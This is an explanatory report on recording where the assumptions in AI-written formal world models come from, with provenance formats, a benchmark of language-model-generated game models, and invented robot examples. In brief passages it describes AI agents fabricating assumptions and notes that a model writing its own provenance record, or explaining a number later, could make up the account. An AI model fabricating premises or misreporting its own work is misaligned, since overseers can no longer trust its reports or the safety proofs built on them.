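# Tracing where assumptions come from in formal world models built with AI

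## World models built by AI, and why a proof does not show where its assumptions came from

A formal world model is a mathematical description of an environment and how it changes, precise enough for a computer to reason about. Engineers have written such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have written them for epidemics and particle collisions. In safety work, the model serves as the premise of a proof that the system under study will not do certain harmful things as long as the environment behaves as the model describes.

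Until recently, people wrote these models by hand, but AI language models can now write large parts of them. An engineer who puts a constant into a model usually has some reason for its value, and a colleague can ask for it. A language model can produce an equally plausible constant that is not based on any measurement, and the finished proof will look the same. Provenance, a record of where each part of a model came from, is one possible remedy.

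### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for resting AI safety on formal world models. Its lead author worked at ARIA, the British research agency that runs the Safeguarded AI programme. The paper defines a family of approaches with three parts. A mathematical world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification, also mathematical, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally that evidence is a formal proof, but it can also be a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows.

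A verifier needs a world model to check for harm, because harm depends on how a system affects its surroundings. Without one, it can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, which cannot establish that the system never injures a pedestrian. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues envisage a specification made of ranked driving rules, and a world model that covers the rest of the vehicle, other road users and their behaviour, the weather, the time of day and the preferences of the people involved. They expect experts to write some of this and data to supply the rest, so even a carefully managed model would have parts that came from quite different sources.

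Proponents of the approach see it as a merit that a world model makes its designers' assumptions explicit. Those assumptions may hold only some of the time, so the model should represent where each of its parts applies and how uncertain that part is. People should also be able to audit the relevant parts, or monitor them while the system runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that writing a world model entirely by hand gives the best understanding of its assumptions, but they doubt that this can work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. One of their proposals for such cases is to have language models write probabilistic programs, whose steps include random choices with stated probabilities. They grade world models from 0 to 5 by the safety each kind would give if it succeeded. A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people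 test against models from the scientific literature, is at level 2. Causal models that human domain experts have fully audited are at level 3, even if machine learning helped to produce them. Programs written by language models could be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Much of the safety therefore comes from auditing, which takes up expert time that automated writing was supposed to save.

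Some of this already happens on a small scale. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which language models write formal models of blockchain contracts and cryptographic protocols for verification tools to analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme. When an agent meets an unfamiliar part of its environment, a language model would use the agent's observations to write a world model as a program in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems. A model checker, which explores the program's possible behaviours, would test it against the specification and return counterexamples that the language model would use to repair it. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experimental results. The model checker also would not test whether the program matches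 the environment, which only the agent's later experience could do.

### What a proof establishes

A proof relative to a world model is conditional. It establishes that if the assumptions hold, the claim holds. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this in exact form for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and drones in which software controls a physical process. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which concerns a model *m* and the artefacts *x* that went into its design (training data, calibration logs), from an operational guarantee G, which concerns a real system *w* in a real environment *e*. An assumption A is a statement about all four that could turn out true or false. The step from paper to world is then:

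(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and assumption A correctly links the model to reality, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. A verifier checks only whether the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, so its proof, however strong, adds no support for A.

As an invented example, suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a stationary obstacle. Its world model contains four numbers: the robot's speed v is at most 2 metres per second, it detects obstacles from 1 metre away, its braking delay τ is at most 0.1 seconds, and its brakes slow it at a rate a of at least 4 metres per second squared. The distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance is vτ + v²/(2a), which is at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. That is less than 1 metre, so the model implies that the robot stops in time. But if the brakes manage only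 2 metres per second squared on a dusty floor, the robot needs 1.2 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no mistake.

The figure of 4 might come from a hundred braking trials, or from a language model that generated a plausible value because its instructions gave none. A proof checker accepts the number in either case, because it checks only whether each step follows from the steps before it. The same limit applies in pure mathematics. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined proofs that an AI system had formalised in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and describes a successful check as establishing the encoded proposition relative to the checker's core, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes, and readers can use the list to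 find unsupported premises, but it does not record why a person or system added each axiom.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the "model gap" as the difference between an environment model and the real deployment environment. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that this gap is closed in an open, changing world. For example, a proof that a storage system survives crashes may assume that the device writes out its data on command when it does not. They say AI agents widen the gap by fabricating assumptions, such as a programming interface that does not exist. In their account of hallucination, the recorded model stays the same while the agent works from a fabricated version. If the AI system writes the world model itself, the fabrication enters the record and becomes a premise. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that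 developers make important assumptions explicit, monitor them and track their versions.

Human authors often document their assumptions poorly, and AI authorship adds to this problem. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024, and concluded that researchers rarely specify their assumptions in a precise, unified and testable form. In particular, the papers often left assumptions about neural networks unstated.

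### Component, assumption, origin, validation status

Tracing the braking figure requires deciding what counts as a part of the model. A *component* is the smallest part of a world model that gets its own record, such as a parameter, a transition between states, an equation or an axiom. In the robot's model, each of the four numbers is a component, and so is the equation for the stopping distance, which treats the braking force as constant.

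An *assumption* is a component that expresses a claim about the world and is taken as given in the proof, such as the braking figure. Defining "hit" as a distance of zero is not an assumption, since it only fixes the meaning of a word. Li and colleagues use "assumption" more broadly, for any condition that links a model to reality. This report uses the narrower sense because a record has to be attached to something in the model.

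A component's *origin* is where its content came from, whether a dataset, the cited literature, a human author or AI generation. Its *validation status* is whether, and how, somebody has checked it against the world. They need separate entries because they vary independently. If a language model generated the braking figure and fifty trials on the warehouse floor then support it, its origin is still AI generation, but its validation status has changed. A figure from a published study of another tyre on another surface has a respectable origin, but nobody has validated it for this robot. A single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" would hide this difference, and would probably lead people to trust the untested published figure over the tested AI-generated one.

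### How faithful the models are

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models translating ordinary language into formal structures achieve high syntactic correctness (the output obeys the rules of the formal language) but low semantic correctness (it captures what the person meant). For open-ended tasks, the survey found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 per cent. It warns that a model checker working from a wrong formula can report that an unsafe plan is safe.

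The most direct test on world models is a benchmark in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026). Five language models had to turn descriptions of situations into stochastic games. A stochastic game specifies the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another given everyone's actions, and what each player can observe. The benchmark has 44 scenarios. Ten are toy cases with hand-written models, which test the scoring software. The others are nine simple games with known rules, eleven open-ended situations with conflicting interests or scarce resources, and fourteen situations in which local culture matters. The analysis covers 410 first attempts, with 135 for the games, 135 for the open-ended situations and 140 for the cultural ones.

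For the games, 134 of the 135 models passed a mechanical audit, which checked, among other things, that each model ran, that its probabilities were consistent and that its states and actions fitted together. Djaffal and colleagues then compared the models with reference versions they had written themselves, and only 28 matched exactly.

For the rest they used F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, 2CP/(C + P). Coverage (C) is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision (P) is the share of the generated model's structure that has a counterpart in the reference. F1 is high only if both are high, so a model with coverage of 0.9 but precision of 0.1 scores 0.18. Before scoring, the software aligns players, states and actions so that differences in names alone do not lower the score, and it follows each game for up to three moves. Across the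 valid game models, the mean F1 was 0.366 and the median was 0.178.

Most of the error on the games came from structure that the reference models do not contain. Coverage exceeded precision for all five language models, and the gap was largest for Claude Opus 5, whose 27 world models were all valid but had a mean precision of 0.142. In the game labelled G6, the reference has two levels of bid, and the scoring rubric rules out invented bid amounts. One of Claude's models contained bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and grew to 101 states. It passed the mechanical audit but had an F1 of about 0.04. A planner working from that model would choose among coordination strategies that the real game does not contain.

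In the open-ended situations, the pattern reversed. Four of the five language models had high precision (0.77 to 0.86) and low coverage (0.21 to 0.38), meaning that what they wrote was mostly justified but they left a good deal out. Claude Opus 5 was again the exception and kept adding components. A record of origins is better suited to catching unjustified additions than omissions, because it can have an entry for an invented bid but not for a stakeholder who was never in the model. Finding omissions requires checks that start from the hazards and requirements. The label "AI generation" alone would not have caught the bids in G6, because a language model also wrote the legitimate parts of that game. A useful record also has to state which sentence of the description, if any, a component is based on.

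The cultural scenarios suggest how unsupported content can enter a world model. Djaffal and colleagues kept a description fixed and changed only the country. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint without evidence. When the location was India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world of eight states in which the robot could get from the evidence to punitive action in two steps. When it was "USA (Native American)", the model wrote a chain of sixteen states. Naming a country barely changed the automated scores for meaning. Each condition had only one sample, and no people have yet judged whether the differences are warranted, so the results justify further work but do not establish bias.

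The mean score of 0.366 is a poor estimate of how wrong the models are, because several formalisations of the same situation can be defensible and the score penalises a model that merely divides a situation more finely than the reference does. In the toy cases, where the software should give nearly full marks, one hand-written candidate scored 0.68 because its level of detail differed from the reference's. A different matching method, reported in the appendix, gave the same game models averages between 0.52 and 0.82, depending on which language model wrote them. These problems do not undermine the weaker finding that a mechanical audit passes nearly everything and cannot tell a faithful model from one with invented details.

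Djaffal and colleagues also acknowledge that their set is small and hand-made, that all cases are discrete and symbolic, and that people have not yet validated the automated checks of meaning. They did not measure how often a wrong structure in these games would lead a planner to a worse decision.

### Whether good enough models are possible

Some critics think verification against a world model fails whether or not anyone can trace the model's assumptions. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems and not to the world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, and the verification did not cover the rest.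 In 2022 a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, whereas fully predicting what a new virus does to a person would involve some 36 trillion cells over years. Even with a perfect model, researchers would lack data on the initial state of the body. Dickson expects AI to give major help with such modelling only once it is superintelligent, which he considers too late. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would prefer that researchers spend the time analysing threats directly.

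Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. A world model can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to prove safety for every one of them, which makes the model less precise but keeps the guarantee sound. The model can also include a bound on its own error. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof over *n* steps should satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Some of their targets are also much narrower than simulating a human body, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

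They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is the weakest reply, because an AI system can predict well without giving people a model they can read. The other replies are more convincing for engineered systems with known boundaries than for human bodies or conversations, where the sceptics arguably still have the stronger case. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 37 per cent, and it needs a value for ε that somebody has grounds to believe.

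The benchmark partly supports each side on AI assistance. Language models well short of superintelligence now write runnable models of small games almost every time, so writing one takes little labour, but these game models are still not reliably faithful to the games. AI authorship also weakens the appeal to explicitness. An assumption written down by a human designer reflects what somebody believed, whereas one written by a language model is just as visible but possibly no person ever held it or looked at it.

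### What a verifier could do with provenance

Suppose every assumption in the robot's model had a provenance record, a structured entry that gives its origin, how it was made, who or what made it and what it was derived from, alongside its validation status. A verifier, either a person or an automated tool, might use these records in three ways if it can also find out which assumptions the proof relies on.

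Weighting gives each assumption a trust value and carries those values through the proof to the claim. The speed limit, which the controller enforces and engineers have tested, would get a high value, and the untested braking figure a low one. The claim that the robot never hits anything would then come with a warning about its weakest assumption, but the values themselves are hard to justify.

In an audit, people or independent tools check selected assumptions against evidence. Expert time is scarce and a large model may have thousands of components, so auditors use the records to choose what to check. An untested AI-generated figure that the safety claim depends on is more worth checking than a constant that three laboratories have measured.

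Quarantine is stricter because it bars an assumption from supporting any claim until somebody has validated it. The verifier then tries to prove the claim again from the remaining assumptions. If the manufacturer's tests on the same kind of floor show that the brakes always decelerate the robot by at least 3 metres per second squared, the robot stops within about 0.87 metres, and the claim can still be proved without the language model's figure. If no validated bound on the brakes exists, the claim remains unproved until someone runs the trials.

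## What a provenance record says about one assumption

Weighting, audit and quarantine all need provenance records that are detailed enough to act on. A record containing only the words "AI generation" gives an auditor reason for suspicion but nothing to look up or test. Web engineers and biologists faced this problem earlier, with data that many people had handled before anyone relied on it, and they developed most of the usable formats. They did not design these formats for safety proofs, so the formats need some adaptation for world models.

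### A robot in a corridor

In an invented example, a delivery robot drives along a service corridor that people seldom enter, and its makers want to prove that it never hits a person. In the model, the robot hits a person if it is still moving when it reaches the spot where that person first appeared. Somebody who walks into the robot does not count. A safety engineer might well object to such a lenient definition, but it is not an assumption. The model has six assumptions, shown here with the short origin label that a hasty modeller might give each one.

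| | Assumption | Origin label |
|---|---|---|
| a | The brakes slow the robot by at least 2.0 m/s² | Test dataset |
| b | Nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m to the robot | AI generation, no source |
| c | The robot's speed is at most 1.2 m/s | Human author |
| d | The robot starts braking at most 0.2 s after somebody appears | Cited datasheet |
| e | An interlock cuts the power when anyone enters the corridor, and keeps it off until they leave | Human author |
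| f | The cut stops the robot before anyone can reach it | Logged tests |

By the warehouse robot's formula, with the reaction time as the delay τ, this robot's stopping distance is at most

vτ + v²/(2a) = 1.2 × 0.2 + 1.2²/(2 × 2.0) = 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 m

Since nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m, the robot stops at least 0.40 m short, and the set {a, b, c, d} proves the claim. The formula adds no assumption, because assumption a is a lower limit on the deceleration at every moment of the stop and the rest follows from the definitions of speed and deceleration.

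The set {e, f} proves the same claim without any distances. Anyone in the corridor must have entered it, so by e the power is off, and by f the robot is standing still before anyone can reach it. A set of assumptions that suffices to prove a claim is a derivation of that claim. This claim has two derivations, and only {a, b, c, d} relies on the distance that a language model wrote without a source.

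### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is a general model of provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes the three types of thing it is built from. An entity is a physical, digital, conceptual or other thing with some fixed aspects. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity's existence or another agent's actions. In the corridor model, assumption d and the datasheet it cites are entities. Reading the datasheet and writing the bound is an activity, and whoever or whatever did it is an agent.

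Four relations carry most of the information:

- *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- *used* links an activity to an entity it drew on.
- *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one that somebody transformed, updated or built upon to make it.
- *wasAttributedTo* links an entity to an agent responsible for it.

The names are in the past tense because PROV describes what has already happened, and not what may or will happen later. (PROV also calls *wasDerivedFrom* "derivation", which has nothing to do with derivations in a proof.)

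The difference between *used* and *wasDerivedFrom* matters a good deal for AI-written models. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from it. Suppose a language model receives a forty-page description of the corridor and writes that nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m, a distance that the description does not contain. The activity used the description, but b does not derive from it in any sense useful to an auditor. A logging tool that recorded every use as a derivation would wrongly list the description as b's source. PROV deliberately leaves open how to determine whether a derivation exists, so a world-model project has to set its own rule, for example that *wasDerivedFrom* requires a passage or data file from which a reader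 could recover the content.

*wasAttributedTo* is shorthand for saying that some unspecified activity produced the entity and that the agent had a part in that activity. This is enough when the activity is unknown or irrelevant. For AI-generated components the activity usually matters, since the same language model might copy a figure in one run and make one up in the next. PROV can record more detail with *wasAssociatedWith*, which links an activity to an agent and, optionally, to a plan, a set of steps the agent intended to follow. The plan is a natural place to record the instructions given to a language model.

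### Telling a person from a program

PROV has three common types of agent: Person, Organization and SoftwareAgent, which it defines as running software. A verifier wants to know whether an assumption came from a person or from software, but stating the agent's type is optional. A record that attributes b to an agent called "modeller-7" is valid PROV even if no reader can find out whether modeller-7 is an engineer or a language model. Anyone who wants to filter a project's assumptions by author therefore has to make the type compulsory. The *Provenance Vocabulary Core Ontology Specification*, which specialises PROV for data on the web, declares human and non-human agents to be disjoint classes, so a record that puts one agent in both is inconsistent.

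When people and programs work together, PROV records the relationship with *actedOnBehalfOf*. A language model can act on behalf of an engineer, who acts on behalf of a company, and both the engineer and the company retain some responsibility for the outcome. Moreau and Missier point out that this chain does not specify how much responsibility each party bears. It also does not show whether the engineer looked at the number. If she did, her review was a separate activity and needs its own entry.

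It is also cleaner to record each validation check as a new activity that used the assumption and generated a test report. Storing validation status as an attribute of the assumption is awkward because PROV entities have fixed aspects, while the status changes from "untested" to "tested". Readers can work out the current status from all the reports, and a later failed test does not erase an earlier success.

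An auditor also needs to know who or what wrote the record. PROV lets users group provenance statements into a named bundle, which is an entity with its own provenance. An auditor could use the bundle's provenance to see whether independent logging software wrote the record for b or the language model described its own work. If the model wrote the record, it could have made up the record as well as the number.

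### Evidence codes in biology

PROV isn't specific to any subject and has no vocabulary for kinds of evidence. Biologists developed one for the Gene Ontology, a shared system of terms for what genes do. Each annotation links a gene to a term and has an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into experimental evidence, evidence from evolutionary trees, computational analysis, statements by authors, statements by curators (the specialists who maintain the database) and automatic annotation. For example, "Inferred from Direct Assay" means the cited paper reports a direct experiment.

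Automatic annotations carry the code "Inferred from Electronic Annotation", or IEA. Curators usually assess the quality of the method but do not review these annotations one by one, and users generally cannot trace them to an experiment. Evidence codes do not rank annotations by quality. According to the Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes*, the Gene Ontology Consortium is confident in all its annotations, but some users may wish to filter them by evidence. Whether the codes track reliability would have to be tested separately.

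IEA describes how an annotation was made, whereas the other codes mostly describe the evidence for it. When software annotates a gene because its sequence resembles a known one, the evidence is similarity and the method is automatic, but no single code in the list records both. On the GO Wiki's *Electronically curated flag*, one contributor complained that some problem of this sort came up at least quarterly, and proposed dropping IEA and recording "manual" or "electronic" in a separate flag. Another replied that a separate flag would add nothing logically. Pairing n evidence codes with a yes-or-no flag gives the same 2n possibilities as listing 2n combined codes. In practice, though, a separate flag makes filtering easy, while combined codes leave existing files unchanged and can exclude combinations that make no sense.

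The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO), a larger vocabulary (1,941 terms in 2021) that many biological databases share, keeps the two questions apart and then combines the answers. It has two roots, "evidence" and "assertion method" (Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues, 2021, *ECO*). The evidence branch contains terms such as "protein BLAST evidence" (BLAST is a program that compares sequences). The method branch has only two terms, automatic assertion and manual assertion. Manual assertion means that a human curator reviewed the evidence. Every type of evidence then has an automatic and a manual version, such as "protein BLAST evidence used in automatic assertion".

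Using one term to answer two questions is manageable when the second question has only two answers, but a world model raises more questions. Four kinds of source, three processes, three types of agent and five validation statuses would require 180 combined terms, even without distinguishing particular kinds of evidence, so separate fields are the better choice.

Even the split between manual and automatic annotations is coarse. UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by transferring manual GO annotations* (2015) describes rules that curators at UniProt, a protein database, write by hand from reviewed proteins. Software applies the rules to unreviewed proteins that meet the conditions, and the results get the code IEA. The code shows that no person looked at the individual result, but not that people wrote the rule. By contrast, a person makes each annotation coded "Inferred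 by Curator". The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Manual annotations that require more than one source of functional data* (2011) reserves this code for annotations that no direct evidence supports but that a curator can infer from other annotations and a knowledge of biology. Such an inference may be excellent, but it is not experimental evidence, even though a person made it.

### Why one origin field is not enough

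Assumptions c and e in the corridor model are similar. An engineer wrote that the robot's speed is at most 1.2 m/s. A reader can't tell from the label "human author" whether she measured the speed, read the limit in the controller's settings, or was stating the limit she wanted.

Recording the source is difficult in a different way when an AI system takes a number from a paper, because the content comes from the literature and the formal version comes from the AI system. If the record has only one field for the source and the modeller enters "literature", she hides the step where the AI system could have got a unit or a condition wrong. Entering "AI generation" instead would hide that there is a paper to check the number against.

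*PAV ontology* (Ciccarese, Soiland-Reyes and colleagues, 2013) proposes terms for this kind of mixture. It extends PROV, which does not itself distinguish authors from curators. In one of its examples, an author writes in a log book that a species "has bigger wings than normal", a curator formalises this as a wingspan of more than 0.5 m, and a third person enters it into a database. PAV records the three roles as *authoredBy*, *curatedBy* and *createdBy*. In formalising the remark, the curator added the 0.5 m figure, which is not in the log book. A safety proof would depend on that figure, and a label crediting it to the log book's author would be misleading.

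PAV also distinguishes between kinds of link to a source. *retrievedFrom* is for an exact copy, *importedFrom* for the same content in another format, *derivedFrom* for content that has been refined or modified, and *sourceAccessedAt* for a source that was only consulted. A blogger who reads a weather forecast and then writes that tomorrow will be nice has consulted the forecast, but the judgement is the blogger's own. Language models that search the web before writing a parameter will produce many *sourceAccessedAt* links, and a reader who takes them for citations will trust the parameter too much. PAV keeps its records simple by storing agents, sources and dates as plain lists, so if two agents consulted three sources, PAV alone cannot show who consulted which. Ciccarese and colleagues recommend adding a full PROV trace where that matters.

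A provenance record for an assumption in a world model seems to need at least four fields. The source is what the assumption is based on, such as a dataset, a passage in a document, a named person's judgement or nothing at all. The process is the step that produced the formal component, such as fitting a curve, extracting a figure, translating a sentence or generating a value freely. The responsible agent is the person or program that carried out the process, with a version number for a program and the name of whoever it acted for. These three fields make up the assumption's origin. The fourth, validation status, is kept separate and records the conditions and results of each check.

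### The records for b and d

Suppose that a language model wrote both b and d, on instructions from the same engineer. All the details are invented.

| Field | Record for b | Record for d |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m to the robot | The robot starts braking at most 0.2 s after somebody appears |
| Source | None found; the site description contains no such distance | Datasheet for the combined scanner and brake controller, revision 3, page 4: maximum response 200 ms, typical 120 ms |
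| Process | Free generation, after an instruction to fill in missing parameters | Extraction of the maximum figure, conversion from milliseconds to seconds |
| Responsible agent | Language model, version 4.2 (software), acting for engineer A (person) | Language model, version 4.2 (software), acting for engineer A (person) |
| Entities used | Site description | Datasheet |
| Derived from | Nothing | Datasheet |
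| Comparison with source | Impossible | Engineer B compared the figure with the datasheet on 5 March 2026; it matches |
| Validation status | Nobody has tested it | Nobody has timed this robot; the datasheet reports the manufacturer's tests on the same controller |
| Author of the record | Logging software, at the time of generation | Logging software; engineer B added the comparison |

If each component were labelled only by who wrote it, both d and b would be labelled "AI generation". With the full records, an auditor can see that they need different checks. The auditor can test d by timing the robot, and knows which figure to expect. There is no document to read for b, so the auditor must go to the corridor and look for doors and corners.

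The record for d also shows why the process should have its own field. If the language model had extracted the typical response of 120 ms, the citation to the datasheet would still be correct, but the bound would be false whenever the controller took longer than that. Engineer B's comparison can catch that mistake, but it can't show that the controller responds within 200 ms once installed on this robot, so comparison with a source and validation against the world have separate rows.

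In PROV's notation, where the prefix "ex" marks names that belong to the project, the history of b looks like this:

```
entity(ex:b, [ ex:statement="nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m" ])
entity(ex:site-description)
entity(ex:instructions, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
activity(ex:fill-gaps)
agent(ex:language-model, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="4.2" ])
agent(ex:engineer-A, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
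used(ex:fill-gaps, ex:site-description)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:b, ex:fill-gaps)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:fill-gaps, ex:language-model, ex:instructions)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:language-model, ex:engineer-A, ex:fill-gaps)
wasAttributedTo(ex:b, ex:language-model)
```

The history of d has the same shape, with the datasheet in place of the site description, and one further line:

```
wasDerivedFrom(ex:d, ex:datasheet)
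```

That line is missing from b's history, which could mean that b has no source or that nobody recorded one. PROV has no relation for "has no source", so the record in the table has to include an explicit "none found" and preferably identify who looked.

### Keeping the record with the claim

A provenance record is of little use if it is separated from the assumption it describes, as when somebody copies a parameter into another model without its documentation. Nanopublications are a format for preventing this. Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues describe each one in *Nanopublications* (2018) as a small package with three main parts. The assertion is a single formal statement, the provenance part describes how somebody arrived at it, and the publication information describes who or what made the package. A fourth, administrative part links the other three.

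In one of their examples, the assertion is that a woodpecker, *Picoides villosus*, ate an insect of the genus *Ips* in conifer woodland in 1962. The provenance part traces this to a study in a 1985 paper. According to the publication information, a software tool created the package from a database attributed to the ecologist Allen Hurlbert in 2017. A single "source" field could name only one of the observation, the paper, the database and the tool, although an error could have been introduced at any of them.

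Each nanopublication has an identifier that includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its content, so even a small change can be detected. If a proof cited assumption b by such an identifier and somebody later changed 1.0 m to 0.8 m, the assumption would no longer match the identifier, and a tool could flag the proof for checking. Kuhn and colleagues also describe indexes, which are nanopublications that list other nanopublications and can define a version of a whole dataset. An index could likewise define a version of a world model.

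A drawback of the nanopublication format is that it treats its content as asserted. *The Semantic Units Framework* notes that the standard nanopublication model does not cover unasserted content, disagreement or defaults. An AI-generated assumption that nobody has endorsed is closer to a proposal than an assertion, and a world-model project would need a way to mark it as a proposal.

### How small a component should be

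Biological models show what happens when the records are too coarse. The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) is a common format for mathematical models of cell processes. SBML models often include the mathematics needed for simulation, but according to *Annotation of SBML models through rule-based semantic integration*, they need not contain explicit information about the full biological context. A simulator will run with an unexplained rate constant, much as a proof checker will accept an unexplained braking figure.

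Modellers drew up guidelines called MIRIAM (Minimum Information Requested in the Annotation of Biochemical Models). As *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* summarises them, a model should cite the article that describes it, correspond closely to that article, and state who created it and when. Its components should also link to entries in public databases. Each link consists of a data collection, an identifier within that collection and, optionally, a qualifier such as "is a version of". A reader can use these links to establish that "Glc" in one model and "Glucose" in another are the same substance.

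A link of this kind identifies what a component represents but does not explain why a parameter has its value. For that, the reader may have only the citation for the whole model, and a paper can contain dozens of parameters from different experiments, along with some that the modellers guessed. *BioModels* reports that curated models in the BioModels database always have annotations for the model as a whole and for its variables, but only sometimes for parameters and mathematical expressions. For a safety proof, parameter annotations matter more, because the claim often depends on a parameter such as the reaction time. In the corridor model, one citation for "the motion model" would cover a, b, c and d together, so the unsourced distance would seem to have been tested with the rest.

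Very small components add overhead. Kuhn and colleagues counted 10.8 million nanopublications, made up of about 379 million triples, which are elementary statements linking one thing to another. An average nanopublication had 35.1 triples, of which only 5.7 belonged to the assertion. The rest included 11.3 for its provenance and 12.7 for publication information, so each triple of content came with about five of administration. Software can write most of these, but people still have to read the ones they audit. A component can also be too small to check. For example, "0.2" is neither true nor false until it has a unit, a quantity and the conditions under which it applies.

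A workable rule is to make each component large enough to be true or false on its own but small enough to have one source, one process and one validation status, and to split it when part of it acquires a different history. Assumption b claims both that no door or corner lets somebody step out within 1.0 m of the robot and that the scanner detects anyone at least that far away. The claim about the corridor can be tested with a tape measure, but the claim about the scanner needs trials with people in dark clothing. One record is enough while neither claim has a source or a test, but once somebody measures the corridor, a shared record would make the claim about the scanner look validated too.

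## Links from hazards and requirements to the parts of the model

Provenance records cannot show what a world model leaves out, because a missing component has no record. To find such gaps, an auditor starts from a list of what could go wrong and links each item to the component that represents it, if there is one.

Software engineers have kept similar links for decades, mostly for requirements, which state what a system must do. A trace link is a recorded, typed connection between two artefacts, such as a hazard (a condition that could lead to harm) and the component that represents it.

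### Following a requirement in both directions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Gotel and Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994). They define traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to use and later revision. They split that life at the requirements specification, the agreed document that lists what the system must do. An engineer can trace a requirement back from this document to whoever asked for it and the statements merged to form it, or forward to the design, code and tests that implement it.

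Their study took a year and involved more than 100 practitioners with nine months to 30 years of experience. It included five focus groups with 37 people from one British company, two rounds of questionnaires (80 sent out with 69 per cent returned, then 39 with 85 per cent returned), some interviews, and observation of people working on requirements. Gotel and Finkelstein also reviewed over 100 tools. The tools mainly helped with tracing forward, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from weak tracing back. The most common complaint was that people could not find or reach the sources of a requirement. These findings are based on practitioners' reports rather than measurements, so they show where the problems were but not how much people would have saved with better records.

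In proof-based safety work, the world model takes the place of the specification. Tracing a component back leads to its source, and tracing it forward leads to the claims that rely on it. Gotel and Finkelstein expected formal methods to solve only the problem of tracing forward. A tool that automatically turns a specification into a program can repeat its steps after a change, but it has no access to the discussions that produced the specification. The same limit applies to proofs. Lean, for example, can list a proof's axioms but not where they came from.

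The study also found that the people who do the work of recording a requirement's origins get little of the benefit, while those who need the information later cannot say in advance what they will want. Practitioners coped by finding the person responsible and asking them. They told Gotel and Finkelstein that a list of contributors in a document field was not enough to find that person, and the problem was worse in projects split into several teams. The paper therefore recommends both recording information at the time and giving explanations later on request.

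AI authorship makes it easier to record how a part of the model was written, but it makes the author's later explanations less dependable. Logging software can store a language model's instructions and inputs with very little effort. A language model asked a month later why it chose a distance of 1.0 m will write a new explanation, which may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the number. The engineer who gave the instructions can still answer questions, though she may never have thought about that distance.

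### A trace matrix for the corridor

A trace matrix is a table with one set of artefacts down the side and another across the top. Each filled cell is a link. Suppose the makers of the delivery robot have listed four hazards and want to link them to the six assumptions in their model. A cell marked "limits" means the assumption limits how bad the hazard can get, and one marked "guards" means the assumption describes a safeguard.

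| Hazard | a: braking | b: distance | c: speed | d: reaction time | e: interlock | f: stop after power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Somebody steps out just ahead of the robot | | limits | | | guards | guards |
| H2: The robot notices somebody late or reacts slowly | | limits | | limits | guards | guards |
| H3: The brakes grip badly on a wet floor | limits | | | | guards | guards |
| H4: A parcel falls off the robot onto somebody | | | | | | |

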